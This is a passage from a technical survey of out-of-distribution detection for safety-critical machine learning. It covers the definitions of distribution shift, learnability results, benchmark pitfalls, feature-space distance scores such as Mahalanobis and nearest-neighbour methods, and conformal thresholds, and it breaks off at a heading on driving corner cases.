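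Pixels in real photographs depend on one another, so the exact figures in this example do not apply to photographs. A uniform brightening would be harder to detect in them because ordinary images also differ in brightness. But a replacement camera might add a faint fixed pattern to every image, which would be easy to recognise with enough examples. All of its images would then be detectably OOD, even if they showed the same runways and the runway detector worked just as well on them.

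Almost any two data sources differ somehow, so nearly all data from another source comes from "a different distribution". The term "out-of-distribution" is useful only if someone specifies the reference distribution and which differences count.

### Choosing the reference distribution

The training data are the usual reference, but safety engineers also care about the operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. The model may also not have learned a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD, because few training images show it. The training settings that give the best overall score may also leave the model unable to recognise a sign that the data cover adequately.

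Hodge and colleagues count the two European signs as OOD with respect to the model but not the ODD. Each sign needs a different remedy. When the car sees the Chinese sign, it should recognise that it has left its domain. For the European signs, the developers should collect more images of the rare one and change the training for the other. Calling that other sign "out-of-distribution" stretches the term, since it occurs in the training distribution and only the model's failure sets it apart.

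### New classes and changes in appearance

The most common way to say which differences count is to distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. Semantic shift is the appearance of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while their classes stay the same, such as a dog in a raincoat. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give these examples and define the terms by the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), and the probability of each label *y* given the input, *P*(*y* | *x*):

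- Covariate shift: *P*(*x*) changes between training and use, and *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same.
- Semantic shift: *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, whether or not *P*(*x*) does.

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) uses the first definition but calls it "distribution shift", a name other researchers use for both kinds.

The formulas are hard to apply to inputs with no counterpart in the training data. If the training distribution never produces foxes, *P*(*y* | *x*) is undefined for a picture of a fox, so one cannot say whether it has changed. In practice, whether a fox is a new class depends on the labels. It is a new class if the labels are "cat" and "dog", and an unfamiliar-looking animal if they are "animal" and "vehicle". For the runway detector, every image shows either a runway or no runway, so no new class can appear. If only new classes counted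 as OOD, a snow-covered runway would not qualify.

A technical fault can also be difficult to classify. Hodge and colleagues list confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit as a cause of covariate shift. But a reading of 30 means a hot day in Celsius and frost in Fahrenheit. If the label is "risk of ice", the correct label for 30 depends on the unit, so confusing the units changes *P*(*y* | *x*).

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang and colleagues, first published in 2021) groups several research fields under one heading, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition (classification that must also reject unknown classes). It divides distribution shifts into semantic and covariate shifts. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues note in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) that most algorithms and benchmarks deal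 only with semantic shift. Ahmed and Courville had earlier defended this focus, arguing that a good classifier should cope with covariate shift instead of rejecting it. Rainey and colleagues reply that researchers are still trying to build such classifiers.

Detecting new classes can conflict with staying accurate under covariate shift. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about out-of-distribution images. It improved the detection of new classes in most of their tests but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. They advise developers to decide whether a model should handle changed inputs or flag them.

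In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) consider "difference in distribution" too ambiguous as a definition, because progress on one kind of OOD data may not carry over to others. They distinguish between transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and recommend that researchers state which kinds of shift their work covers.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by acting in an environment, has even more parts that can change. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) identify five: the starting conditions, the way the model observes its surroundings, the mechanism that produces its actions, the effects of those actions, and the rewards. A delivery robot, for example, might start on an unfamiliar street, have a dirty camera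 or encounter ice. In published benchmarks and their own experiments on small grid worlds, they found that the ranking of methods depended on which part changed and that no method was best for all five, so a robot's performance with a dirty camera is a poor guide to its performance on ice.

### When OOD detection is learnable

A detector usually has to learn from in-distribution examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, examined when this is possible. They consider a set of situations, each with one in-distribution source and one OOD source. The learner receives examples only from the in-distribution source. The error of a rule *h* is:

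*R*_α(*h*) = (1 − α) *R*_in(*h*) + α *R*_out(*h*)

Here, α is the share of inputs that are OOD, and *R*_in and *R*_out are the errors on in-distribution and OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error any available rule can achieve. The same bound on the remaining gap must hold in every situation.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires the following equation for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

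min *R*_α = (1 − α) min *R*_in + α min *R*_out

Strictly, each minimum is the lowest value that the rules can approach. The equation holds only if there is no trade-off between the two kinds of error, so it fails for the two sensors. Accepting every reading makes *R*_in zero, and rejecting every reading makes *R*_out zero, so the right side is zero. But if half of the readings are OOD, the lowest combined error is 31%. Overlap between the sources therefore makes detection unlearnable in this sense, even though a rule with 69% accuracy exists. The learner cannot determine from the working sensor's examples that 0.5 is the best threshold.

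Separate supports do not solve the problem in general. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- The set of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way.
- For every input, at least one rule would reject it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept.

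Ordinary neural networks usually meet the first two conditions, and the third holds when the input space is infinite. For fully connected networks, detection with separate supports is learnable only if the input space is finite. Digital images formally meet this requirement, since the number of possible images is finite, at about 10^7,398 for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. But with so many possible inputs, a guarantee about ever-larger samples is of little use.

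Fang and colleagues' positive results depend on restricting the possible data distributions. If the input space is bounded and there are finitely many possible in-distribution sources, detection is learnable exactly when each of these sources has a rule that is nearly optimal both for it and for every OOD source that might accompany it. They conclude that no single detection algorithm will work in every situation.

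Garov and Chaudhuri relaxed the definition by letting the required sample size vary between situations. They showed that separate supports are still not enough, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. For any learning algorithm, there is a situation in which its expected error is at least α(1 − α), or 25% if half of the inputs are OOD. They then examined which additional assumptions would help.

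| What the designers can assume | Learnable if the sample size may vary | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap of known width separates the supports | yes | yes, if the in-distribution support has a known maximum diameter |
| The supports do not overlap, and the density of either source changes at a limited rate | yes | yes, with the same limit on diameter |
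| The supports do not overlap, and the in-distribution support is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
| As in the previous row, and the in-distribution source has a density | yes | no |

If every OOD input is known to be more than a distance τ from the in-distribution support, the detector can safely accept everything within τ of a training example. With enough examples, these accepted regions cover nearly all in-distribution inputs.

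The number of examples needed can still be impossibly large. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly through a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 2τ. The region around each example fills at most 1/2^3,072 of the ball, so covering most of it takes more than 10^924 examples. If the inputs fill a flat, ten-dimensional ball of the same radius, the same calculation gives a minimum of several hundred. The theorem is therefore more relevant to data that vary in few directions, but the designers still have to know the width of the gap.

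### How benchmarks decide

Researchers who compare detectors usually follow a convention of treating every test image from one dataset as in-distribution and every test image from another as OOD. In the likelihood experiments, for instance, a house number was OOD because it came from SVHN.

This convention fails if both collections show the same kinds of object. *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) reports that some of the supposedly OOD images in test sets for ImageNet-1K contained objects from that collection's 1,000 classes.

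Such errors can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 20% of the images in an OOD test set show known classes. A detector that recognises new classes perfectly cannot distinguish these images from other in-distribution ones, so its AUROC is 90%. Another detector that responds to a difference in image compression between the two collections could reach 100% without recognising any new classes.

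ImageNet-OOD, which William Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky published in 2024, aims to separate semantic shift from covariate shift more cleanly. Li and colleagues used it to test detectors that treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign of OOD data. Even with this benchmark, the AUROC was only about 60% when the detectors had to distinguish its images from ImageNet images with several correct labels. If a photograph shows a desk, a laptop and a mug, a classifier may be unsure which label to choose, even though it has been trained on all three.

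### Definitions relative to a model and its task

Another approach is to judge an input by whether a particular model can handle it. In *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection: A Model-Specific Perspective* (2023), Averly and Chao proposed that a detector should reject any input the model would misclassify, whether the cause is a new class, a changed appearance or an ordinary mistake. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes a similar approach called "out-of-model-scope detection". Its experiments showed that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection does not identify which is best at catching errors.

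Under this approach, trivial differences don't matter. Images from the replacement camera would be acceptable as long as the runway detector still worked on them. The snow-covered runway would be a problem if the detector missed it, even though it isn't a new class.

However, the definition no longer concerns distributions. An ordinary image similar to the training data would count as out of scope if the model got it wrong. An image of random noise could count as in scope if the runway detector correctly answered "no runway", perhaps by luck. The classification would also change whenever the developers retrained the model, so they could not use it to specify in advance which inputs the system must handle.

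Li and colleagues keep the original question, whether an input comes from a different distribution, and argue that detectors based on ordinary classifiers cannot reliably answer it. These detectors measure either how far an input's internal activations are from those of the training data or how unsure the classifier is about the label. A classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its known classes apart, and those features may not distinguish the known classes from a new one.

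They demonstrated this with a network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which labeled 95% of images from these classes correctly. This task does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs. With dogs as the OOD class, a detector based on the network's activations had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

In the experiment, a method that represents uncertainty about the model's own parameters got worse at OOD detection when it was trained on more data from the known classes. The model becomes more certain of its parameters as the data increase, even though a new class can be just as unfamiliar as before.

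A classifier can be given an "anything else" class to detect OOD inputs, but the training examples for that class have to resemble the OOD inputs the system will meet. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Li and colleagues acknowledge that meeting this requirement is often unrealistic, for instance in self-driving cars.

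Estimating the probability that an input is OOD, as they recommend, requires choosing which alternatives to consider, as likelihood ratios do. Their criticism is strong evidence against treating a classifier's uncertainty as a general OOD detector, but it does not provide a definition of OOD that avoids this choice.

### Out-of-distribution and out-of-task radar images

Rainey and colleagues tested whether OOD inputs are the ones a model handles badly. They trained 50 networks to recognise ten types of object in radar images. The training images were simulations with heavy random noise added, which had made the networks better at classifying real measurements.

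The OOD detector measured the distance between the network's activations for each new image and those for its nearest neighbour in a reference set of noisy simulations. It flagged an image if this distance was greater than for 99% of the reference images. Rainey and colleagues call data "out-of-task" if the network classifies them too poorly for the user's needs. They examined four of the 50 networks in detail, which differed in accuracy on real measurements.

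| Test images | Flagged as OOD | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulations without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real measurements from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real measurements from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household-type objects | 100% | no correct class |
| Random noise | 100% | no correct class |

OOD data are not always a problem for the model, and the simulations without noise are the clearest example. The detector flagged most of them for three of the four networks, but all four classified them about as accurately as the noisy ones. Removing noise makes an image different from the reference data without making it harder to recognise. The detector flagged far fewer of the real measurements from similar angles, although the networks classified those less accurately.

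Among the real measurements from similar angles, however, all four networks were more accurate on unflagged images than on flagged ones. The best network classified 92% of the unflagged images and 78% of the flagged ones correctly, and the worst classified 76% and 52%. A detector can therefore help rank inputs from one source even if it is a poor guide to which source will cause errors.

The study used one network design and one main detector. Rainey and colleagues report similar results with another method, but had not yet published them. They also chose the amount of training noise by testing on some of the real measurements, so the reported accuracy on those images may be slightly too high. The steeper-angle set had only 114 images from two of the ten types, so its figures are less certain. The counterexample still holds, because even one kind of data that is OOD and easy to classify shows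 that OOD data is not always hard to classify.

### Models trained on vast or undisclosed data

Foundation models are trained on very large, varied collections and serve many purposes, so hardly anything might seem OOD for them. Li and colleagues examined this with DINOv2, a 2023 image model trained on unlabeled internet-scale data. They trained a simple classifier to separate the model's activations for ImageNet images from those for ImageNet-OOD images. The classifier was trained on examples of both kinds, which a real detector would not be, but its AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100%.

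Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible because the activations do not separate the two kinds of image. The test shows this only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better. The experimenters also defined OOD relative to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, not the data DINOv2 learned from, so DINOv2 may have seen objects like those in ImageNet-OOD during training.

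Their experiment with text raises the same question. They trained BART, a language model from 2020, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set each detector to accept 95% of examples from the training collection, MultiNLI. The detectors based on uncertainty accepted more than 95% of examples from another collection, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third, QNLI. Li and colleagues count these as failures. But SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI, so accepting its examples could be the right decision for a user who only wants correct answers. QNLI has a different task, which is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

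The definitions in this section are even harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. Such a model assigns a positive probability to every sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), so no text is outside the support of its own distribution. Absence from the training data is not informative either, because nearly every long prompt is new. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens. Free-form answers usually have no fixed list of classes, so semantic shift has no clear meaning for them. If the developer does not disclose the training data, users cannot even collect a reference sample.

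Hodge and colleagues describe a similar limit for cars. A fully autonomous car has to drive anywhere, so its ODD is the whole world and no situation lies outside it. The only gaps left are in what the model has learned, and finding them requires evidence about the model itself.

A user can still choose a narrower reference distribution. An airline that uses a language model to summarise maintenance reports could compare new reports with last year's. Reports on a newly bought type of aircraft would then be OOD, even if the model had read that aircraft's manuals during training. The airline would learn from this comparison that its earlier tests may no longer apply, but not whether the summaries are wrong. It would also need a way to measure how much two reports differ, and counting the words they share would be a poor one.

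## Distances measured in a model's learned features

A trained model offers a way to measure such differences. As it processes an input, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations or features, and inputs with similar content tend to have similar features. In the space of these lists, called the model's feature space, two maintenance reports about the same fault can be close together even if they share few words.

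### What a trained network keeps and discards

The classifier ResNet-18 computes 512 features in its last layer before the output. The output layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these features. Li and colleagues pointed out that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its known classes apart.

Measuring distance in learned features can correct some of the errors of pixel distance, which rated moving a bright line sideways as a larger change to an image than removing it. ResNet-18 applies the same small filters at every position and averages their responses, so moving the line can leave the features almost unchanged, while removing it also removes the filters' responses to it.

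Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average features, using the Mahalanobis distance explained below. This was about as accurate as the network's own output layer, showing that the features contain a lot of information about the known classes.

The final features contain less information about everything else. Lee and colleagues found that, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, features from earlier layers were often better than the final features for detecting OOD images. Jaziri and colleagues point out that adding a few black pixels to an image hardly changes a network's later features, even though the pixels are clearly abnormal.

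Feature spaces still have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, enough for distances to become nearly equal. But training gathers the images of each class into a cluster, which preserves some contrast between near and far points.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a centre, relative to how much the data usually vary in that direction. Lee and colleagues turned it into an OOD score in five steps:

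1. Run every training image through the network and record its feature vector *z*.
2. Average the vectors of each class *c* to get the class mean μ_*c*.
3. Subtract from each vector its own class mean, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
4. For a new image, compute the squared distance to each class: *M*_*c* = (*z* − μ_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_*c*).
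5. Take the smallest *M*_*c* as the score and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually choose the value that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

Suppose there is one class and two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the centre in ordinary distance. Because the features usually rise and fall together, the data have a standard deviation of 1.38 along the diagonal through (1, 1), but only 0.32 along the diagonal through (1, −1). Dividing 1.41 by these gives Mahalanobis distances of 1.03 and 4.47. If the features are normally distributed, 59% of inputs have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (1, 1), but only about 1 in 22,000 has a larger one than (1, −1).

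The point (1, −1) is a corner case in BSI's sense, like the misty midday in the runway example, because the combination is rare even though neither value is rare on its own, each being only one standard deviation from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance can therefore find such cases without anyone listing the combinations.

However, Mahalanobis distance detects only combinations that break a straight-line relationship between features. If the data form a ring, for example, the coordinates are uncorrelated and its empty centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. Learned features also have no names, so an engineer cannot work out what to test from an unusual combination of features 17 and 301.

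Chemists have long used a closely related measure. A model that predicts a molecule's toxicity from a few numerical descriptors, such as its weight, has an applicability domain, the region in which users can rely on its predictions. One common way to set the limits of this region uses leverage. If the rows of a matrix *X* contain a 1 and the descriptors of each of *n* training molecules, and *x* is the same list for a new molecule, its leverage is:

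*h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x* = 1/*n* + *M*/(*n* − 1)

where *M* is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average training molecule. A usual warning level is three times the average leverage in the training data. With 100 molecules and two descriptors, the average is 0.03 and the warning level is 0.09. If the descriptors have a correlation of 0.9, as in the example above, (1, 1) has a leverage of 0.02 and (1, −1) has one of 0.21, so only (1, −1) triggers the warning. In linear regression, leverage also determines how uncertain a prediction is. The Mahalanobis distance in a neural network's features has no such guaranteed link to error.

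### Why the length of the feature vector matters

The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to density if each class has a normal distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix. Real features often violate these assumptions. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a standard normality test to a network's features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and every class failed.

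Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that, in models where the score worked badly, feature vector length varied much more than it would under a normal distribution. Images with longer vectors received larger distances, whether or not they were OOD. An image of a single colour activates the network only weakly, so its vector is often short and the detector may classify it as in-distribution.

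To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class means and covariance, so that only its direction matters. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. The improvement illustrates Le Lan and Dinh's point that a density-based score depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

"Far" OOD data is very different from the training data in content and style, as house numbers are from the photographs in CIFAR-10. "Near" OOD data resembles the training data. For example, the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show different classes in the same format. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examines why the Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD data.

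The squared distance adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, including many in which known and new classes look alike. A large difference in one direction therefore barely changes the total, as in the earlier example with 3,072 coordinates.

Ren and colleagues subtract a second distance:

RMD_*c* = *M*_*c* − *M*₀

Here, *M*₀ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all training images, using a covariance matrix that ignores their classes. The score is the smallest RMD_*c*. Directions in which all classes have the same mean contribute equally to both distances, so their contributions cancel and only the directions that distinguish the classes affect the score. Apart from constants, RMD_*c* is a likelihood ratio whose background distribution is that of the whole training set.

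In a model trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 differed clearly from the known classes only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The other directions mainly added noise to the ordinary score. The relative distance helped in this and several other tests:

| Training data and OOD data | Model | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% |
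| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, pretrained only | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown user requests | BERT, pretrained only | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| Known and unknown user requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Known and unknown DNA sequences | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 72.0% |

Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on the known classes, removed the advantage of the relative distance for the Vision Transformer and for user requests, but not for DNA sequences. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning often leaves few features that fail to distinguish the classes, so the subtraction has less to remove.

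The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. If a severe sensor fault moves an input 20 standard deviations from normal in a direction that does not distinguish the classes, both squared distances grow by 400 and the relative distance stays the same, so the fault could go unnoticed.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoided assumptions about the shape of each class by comparing a new input with individual training examples:

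1. Compute the feature vector of every training image and divide it by its length.
2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Sort the training images by their Euclidean distance from the new image.
4. Take the distance to the *k*-th nearest as the score, and flag the image if it exceeds the threshold.

Because all vectors have length 1, the distance between two vectors at an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2). An image at an angle of 20 degrees to its *k*-th neighbour scores 0.35, and one at 60 degrees scores 1. With *k* = 1, a single odd training image could make a strange input seem familiar. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet.

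*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) places the two approaches at opposite ends of a range. The Mahalanobis distance summarises the data with a few means and a covariance matrix, while the neighbour score depends on local detail, so it can flag a point in the empty centre of a ring or between two clusters. Software testers use related distances, called "surprise adequacy", to choose test inputs.

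For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the neighbour score had an average AUROC of 84.4%, compared with 55.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Storing a random 1% of the training images worked equally well, at 84.6%.

The comparison favoured the neighbour score, because only that score used vectors scaled to equal length. In Sun and colleagues' tests on another ImageNet model, the neighbour score missed 38% of OOD images with this scaling and about 99% without it, at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

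Their theoretical argument also relies on an assumption about the OOD data. They showed that a threshold on the *k*-th distance can reproduce the optimal rule based on estimated densities if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where in-distribution inputs are scarce. This amounts to choosing a uniform background in feature space, as density scores do in pixel space.

### Learning with a subset of features

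Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, addressed the effect of dimension on the neighbour score. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, changes how the network learns. For every image and class, it keeps only the *s* features that contribute most to the score for that class:

*f*_*c*(*x*) = the sum of the *s* largest values of *w*_*cj* *h*_*j*(*x*)

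Here, *h*_*j* is feature *j* and *w*_*cj* is its weight for class *c*. A feature that responds to tails might matter for the class "dog" but not for "bird". After training, the detector uses the ordinary neighbour score.

They tested this on a DenseNet with 342 features, trained on CIFAR-100. Keeping a quarter of the features for each class score raised the average AUROC from 85.3% to 90.8%. In a near-OOD test with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, AUROC rose from 87.9% to 89.8%. Keeping only 5% of the features worked less well than keeping a quarter, probably because it discarded useful information.

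Ghosal and colleagues explain the improvement with a theorem about the gap in average density between in-distribution and OOD inputs. The neighbour score estimates this gap with an error of at most a constant times:

(*k*/*N*)^(1/*m*) + 1/√*k*

where *N* is the number of training examples and *m* the number of features. With *k* = 20 and *N* = 50,000, the first term is 0.46 for 10 features, 0.91 for 86 and 0.98 for 342. Reducing 342 features to a quarter therefore barely improves the bound. The final distance, as they define it, also still uses the whole feature vector.

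Their comparisons suggest that which features are used matters more than how many. Training with randomly chosen features gave an AUROC of 85.0%, about the same as ordinary training, although it reduced the miss rate from 47% to 42%. Choosing the least relevant features lowered the AUROC to 80.8%. This fits Zimek and colleagues' earlier observation that irrelevant coordinates can mask a signal.

### Performance on near and far OOD data

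*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared 17 detectors using the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark protocol. Its ImageNet results are averages over three classifiers: a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and two transformers (Swin-B and ViT-B). Its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results come from a ResNet-18.

The table shows the average AUROC for five of the detectors. The near-OOD test sets for ImageNet are SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The CIFAR columns combine near and far OOD data.

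| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence in its top class | 74.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% | 78.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 71.2% | 86.2% | 88.1% | 66.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.7% | 89.8% | 91.8% | 78.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 78.5% | 93.9% | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| MahaVar | 80.0% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 83.8% |

MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's own method, extends Mahalanobis++ by adding the variance of an image's distances to the class means. A familiar image is close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances vary widely, while an image of a new kind of object may be moderately far from all of them. The method draws on neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the features of each class cluster more tightly around their mean and the means become equally far apart.

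No method scored highest in every test. MahaVar had the best average on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but the neighbour score was best on CIFAR-10. SCALE and ASH-S, which alter the activations before computing the classifier's output, scored highest on ResNet-50. On Swin-B, however, SCALE fell to 63.6% and ASH-S to 23.2%, far worse than guessing. Results from one type of network may therefore not hold for another.

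Kim and Yoon chose the weight of the variance term using validation images that included OOD examples, which a real team may not have. This probably does not explain the method's advantage, because a version without the weight did slightly better on ResNet-50 (88.4% against 88.2%).

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that simple scores based on the classifier's output are competitive on near-OOD data but poor on far-OOD data, while the Mahalanobis distance is weak on near-OOD data. The first two rows of the table show the same pattern. Mahalanobis++ beats both in every column, which means that much of the Mahalanobis distance's weakness came from the length of the feature vectors. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), the Mahalanobis distance made almost no errors on general far-OOD images but more on bubbles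 and particles.

Using the covariance matrix helped identify the corner case in the two-feature example, but it makes little difference here. With feature vectors scaled to equal length, Kim and Yoon got an average AUROC of 87.4% on ImageNet using the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean, and 87.8% using the Mahalanobis distance. These benchmarks mostly test for new kinds of object, so they may contain few inputs that differ only in an unusual combination of features.

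A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many out-of-distribution inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, MahaVar missed 16% of the iNaturalist images but 76% of those in SSB-Hard.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps a new object to nearly the same features as a familiar one. If the two feature vectors are identical, every score computed from them is identical, so a better distance measure cannot tell the objects apart. For example, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and its features hardly distinguished dogs from those classes.

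Inputs very different from the training data can still be close to it in feature space. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested photographs of faces on ResNet-50 classifiers. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 77.2% when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, but only 28.2% when it was trained on CIFAR-100. In the CIFAR-100 model, a face usually had a smaller distance than a new image of a known class. The paper attributes this to object classifiers having no class boundary that a face would have to cross.

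The Mahalanobis distance can get worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as a network gets better at classification. When Ren and colleagues trained a network on DNA sequences, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% in the later part of training, while the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative Mahalanobis distance improved along with the accuracy, so the features still contained some useful information that the ordinary distance obscured.

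Researchers disagree about whether training should make the classes more compact. Sun and colleagues found that contrastive training, which draws images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, improved the neighbour score. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards the centre of their class, harms OOD detection. Both can be right, because tight clusters help only if new objects fall outside them, and we cannot tell from the training data whether they will.

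One remedy is to take the features from a model with broader training. With CIFAR-100 as the reference data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance in the ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 48.3%, while a neighbour score based on DINOv2 reached 93.0%. But DINOv2 reached only 88.1% on house numbers, and the only method in the paper to reach at least 94% on all four main benchmarks was its own, which combines features from several models.

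### When two models disagree

An input's distance from the data depends on the model that supplies the features. Müller and Hein compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a test set designed to contain no objects from ImageNet's classes. Detection by Mahalanobis distance missed 58.2% of the OOD images with a SwinV2 model's features and 31.3% with a Vision Transformer's, although the SwinV2 model was the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%).

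Models with the same design and training data can still give different results. Rainey and colleagues' radar networks differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Out of the same 1,345 noise-free simulated images, the detector flagged 650 using one network's features and 1,238 using another's. It therefore flagged at least 588 images with only one of the two networks.

This is acceptable for monitoring one particular network, but a specification needs a definition that retraining does not change.

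### Thresholds and conformal p-values

Using a distance to classify an input as OOD requires a threshold. One convention is to compare detectors at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, but this may be a poor choice in operation. A camera that takes ten in-distribution images a second would produce about 30 false alarms a minute. Raising the threshold reduces these alarms but lets more OOD images through.

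The results also depend on other settings, such as *k*. In one of the radar networks, raising *k* from 1 to 100 lowered the share of steep-angle measurements flagged as OOD from 89% to 72%, with the intended false-alarm rate kept at 1%.

Conformal p-values provide a way to control false alarms for any score. The team sets aside *n* calibration inputs from the reference distribution that it did not use to train the model or build the score. If a higher score *s* means a more unusual input, the p-value of a new input *x* is:

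*p*(*x*) = (1 + the number of calibration inputs with a score of at least *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

If four of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A team that wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% flags every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less.

The guarantee does not require the data to be normally distributed and holds in any number of dimensions. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, apart from ties. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of being among the ten highest. This rate is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999, the rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

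The guarantee does not cover how many OOD inputs the detector will catch. A score drawn at random would also give valid p-values, but would flag only 1% of OOD inputs. Jaziri and colleagues extend an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues to show that, under mild conditions, any single score has this weakness for some kinds of OOD data. They construct distributions that differ from the reference distribution but produce exactly the same scores, so no threshold can separate them from it.

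A p-value of 0.005 also does not mean that the input has a 99.5% probability of being OOD. Calculating that probability would require knowing more about the OOD source, as with the two sensors. The team still has to choose the reference distribution, the features and the acceptable rate of false alarms. If the calibration images come from Spain and the aircraft now flies in Norway, the 1% guarantee no longer applies.

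Even in Spain, the guarantee covers ordinary approaches as a whole, not each condition separately. If 0.8% of approaches have visibility below 2 km, the detector could flag every one of them and still keep its false-alarm rate below 1%. It would then reject edge cases that the designers included in the ODD.

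## Corner cases defined by the model's own errors and behaviour

Safety engineers usually want to know which inputs a model will get wrong, and an input's distance from the training data only partly predicts that. Under some definitions, therefore, an input is a corner case if the model makes an error on it, would make one after a small change, or responds to it unusually. An older approach in automated driving is to list the types of situation that cause trouble.

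### Lists of corner cases for driving

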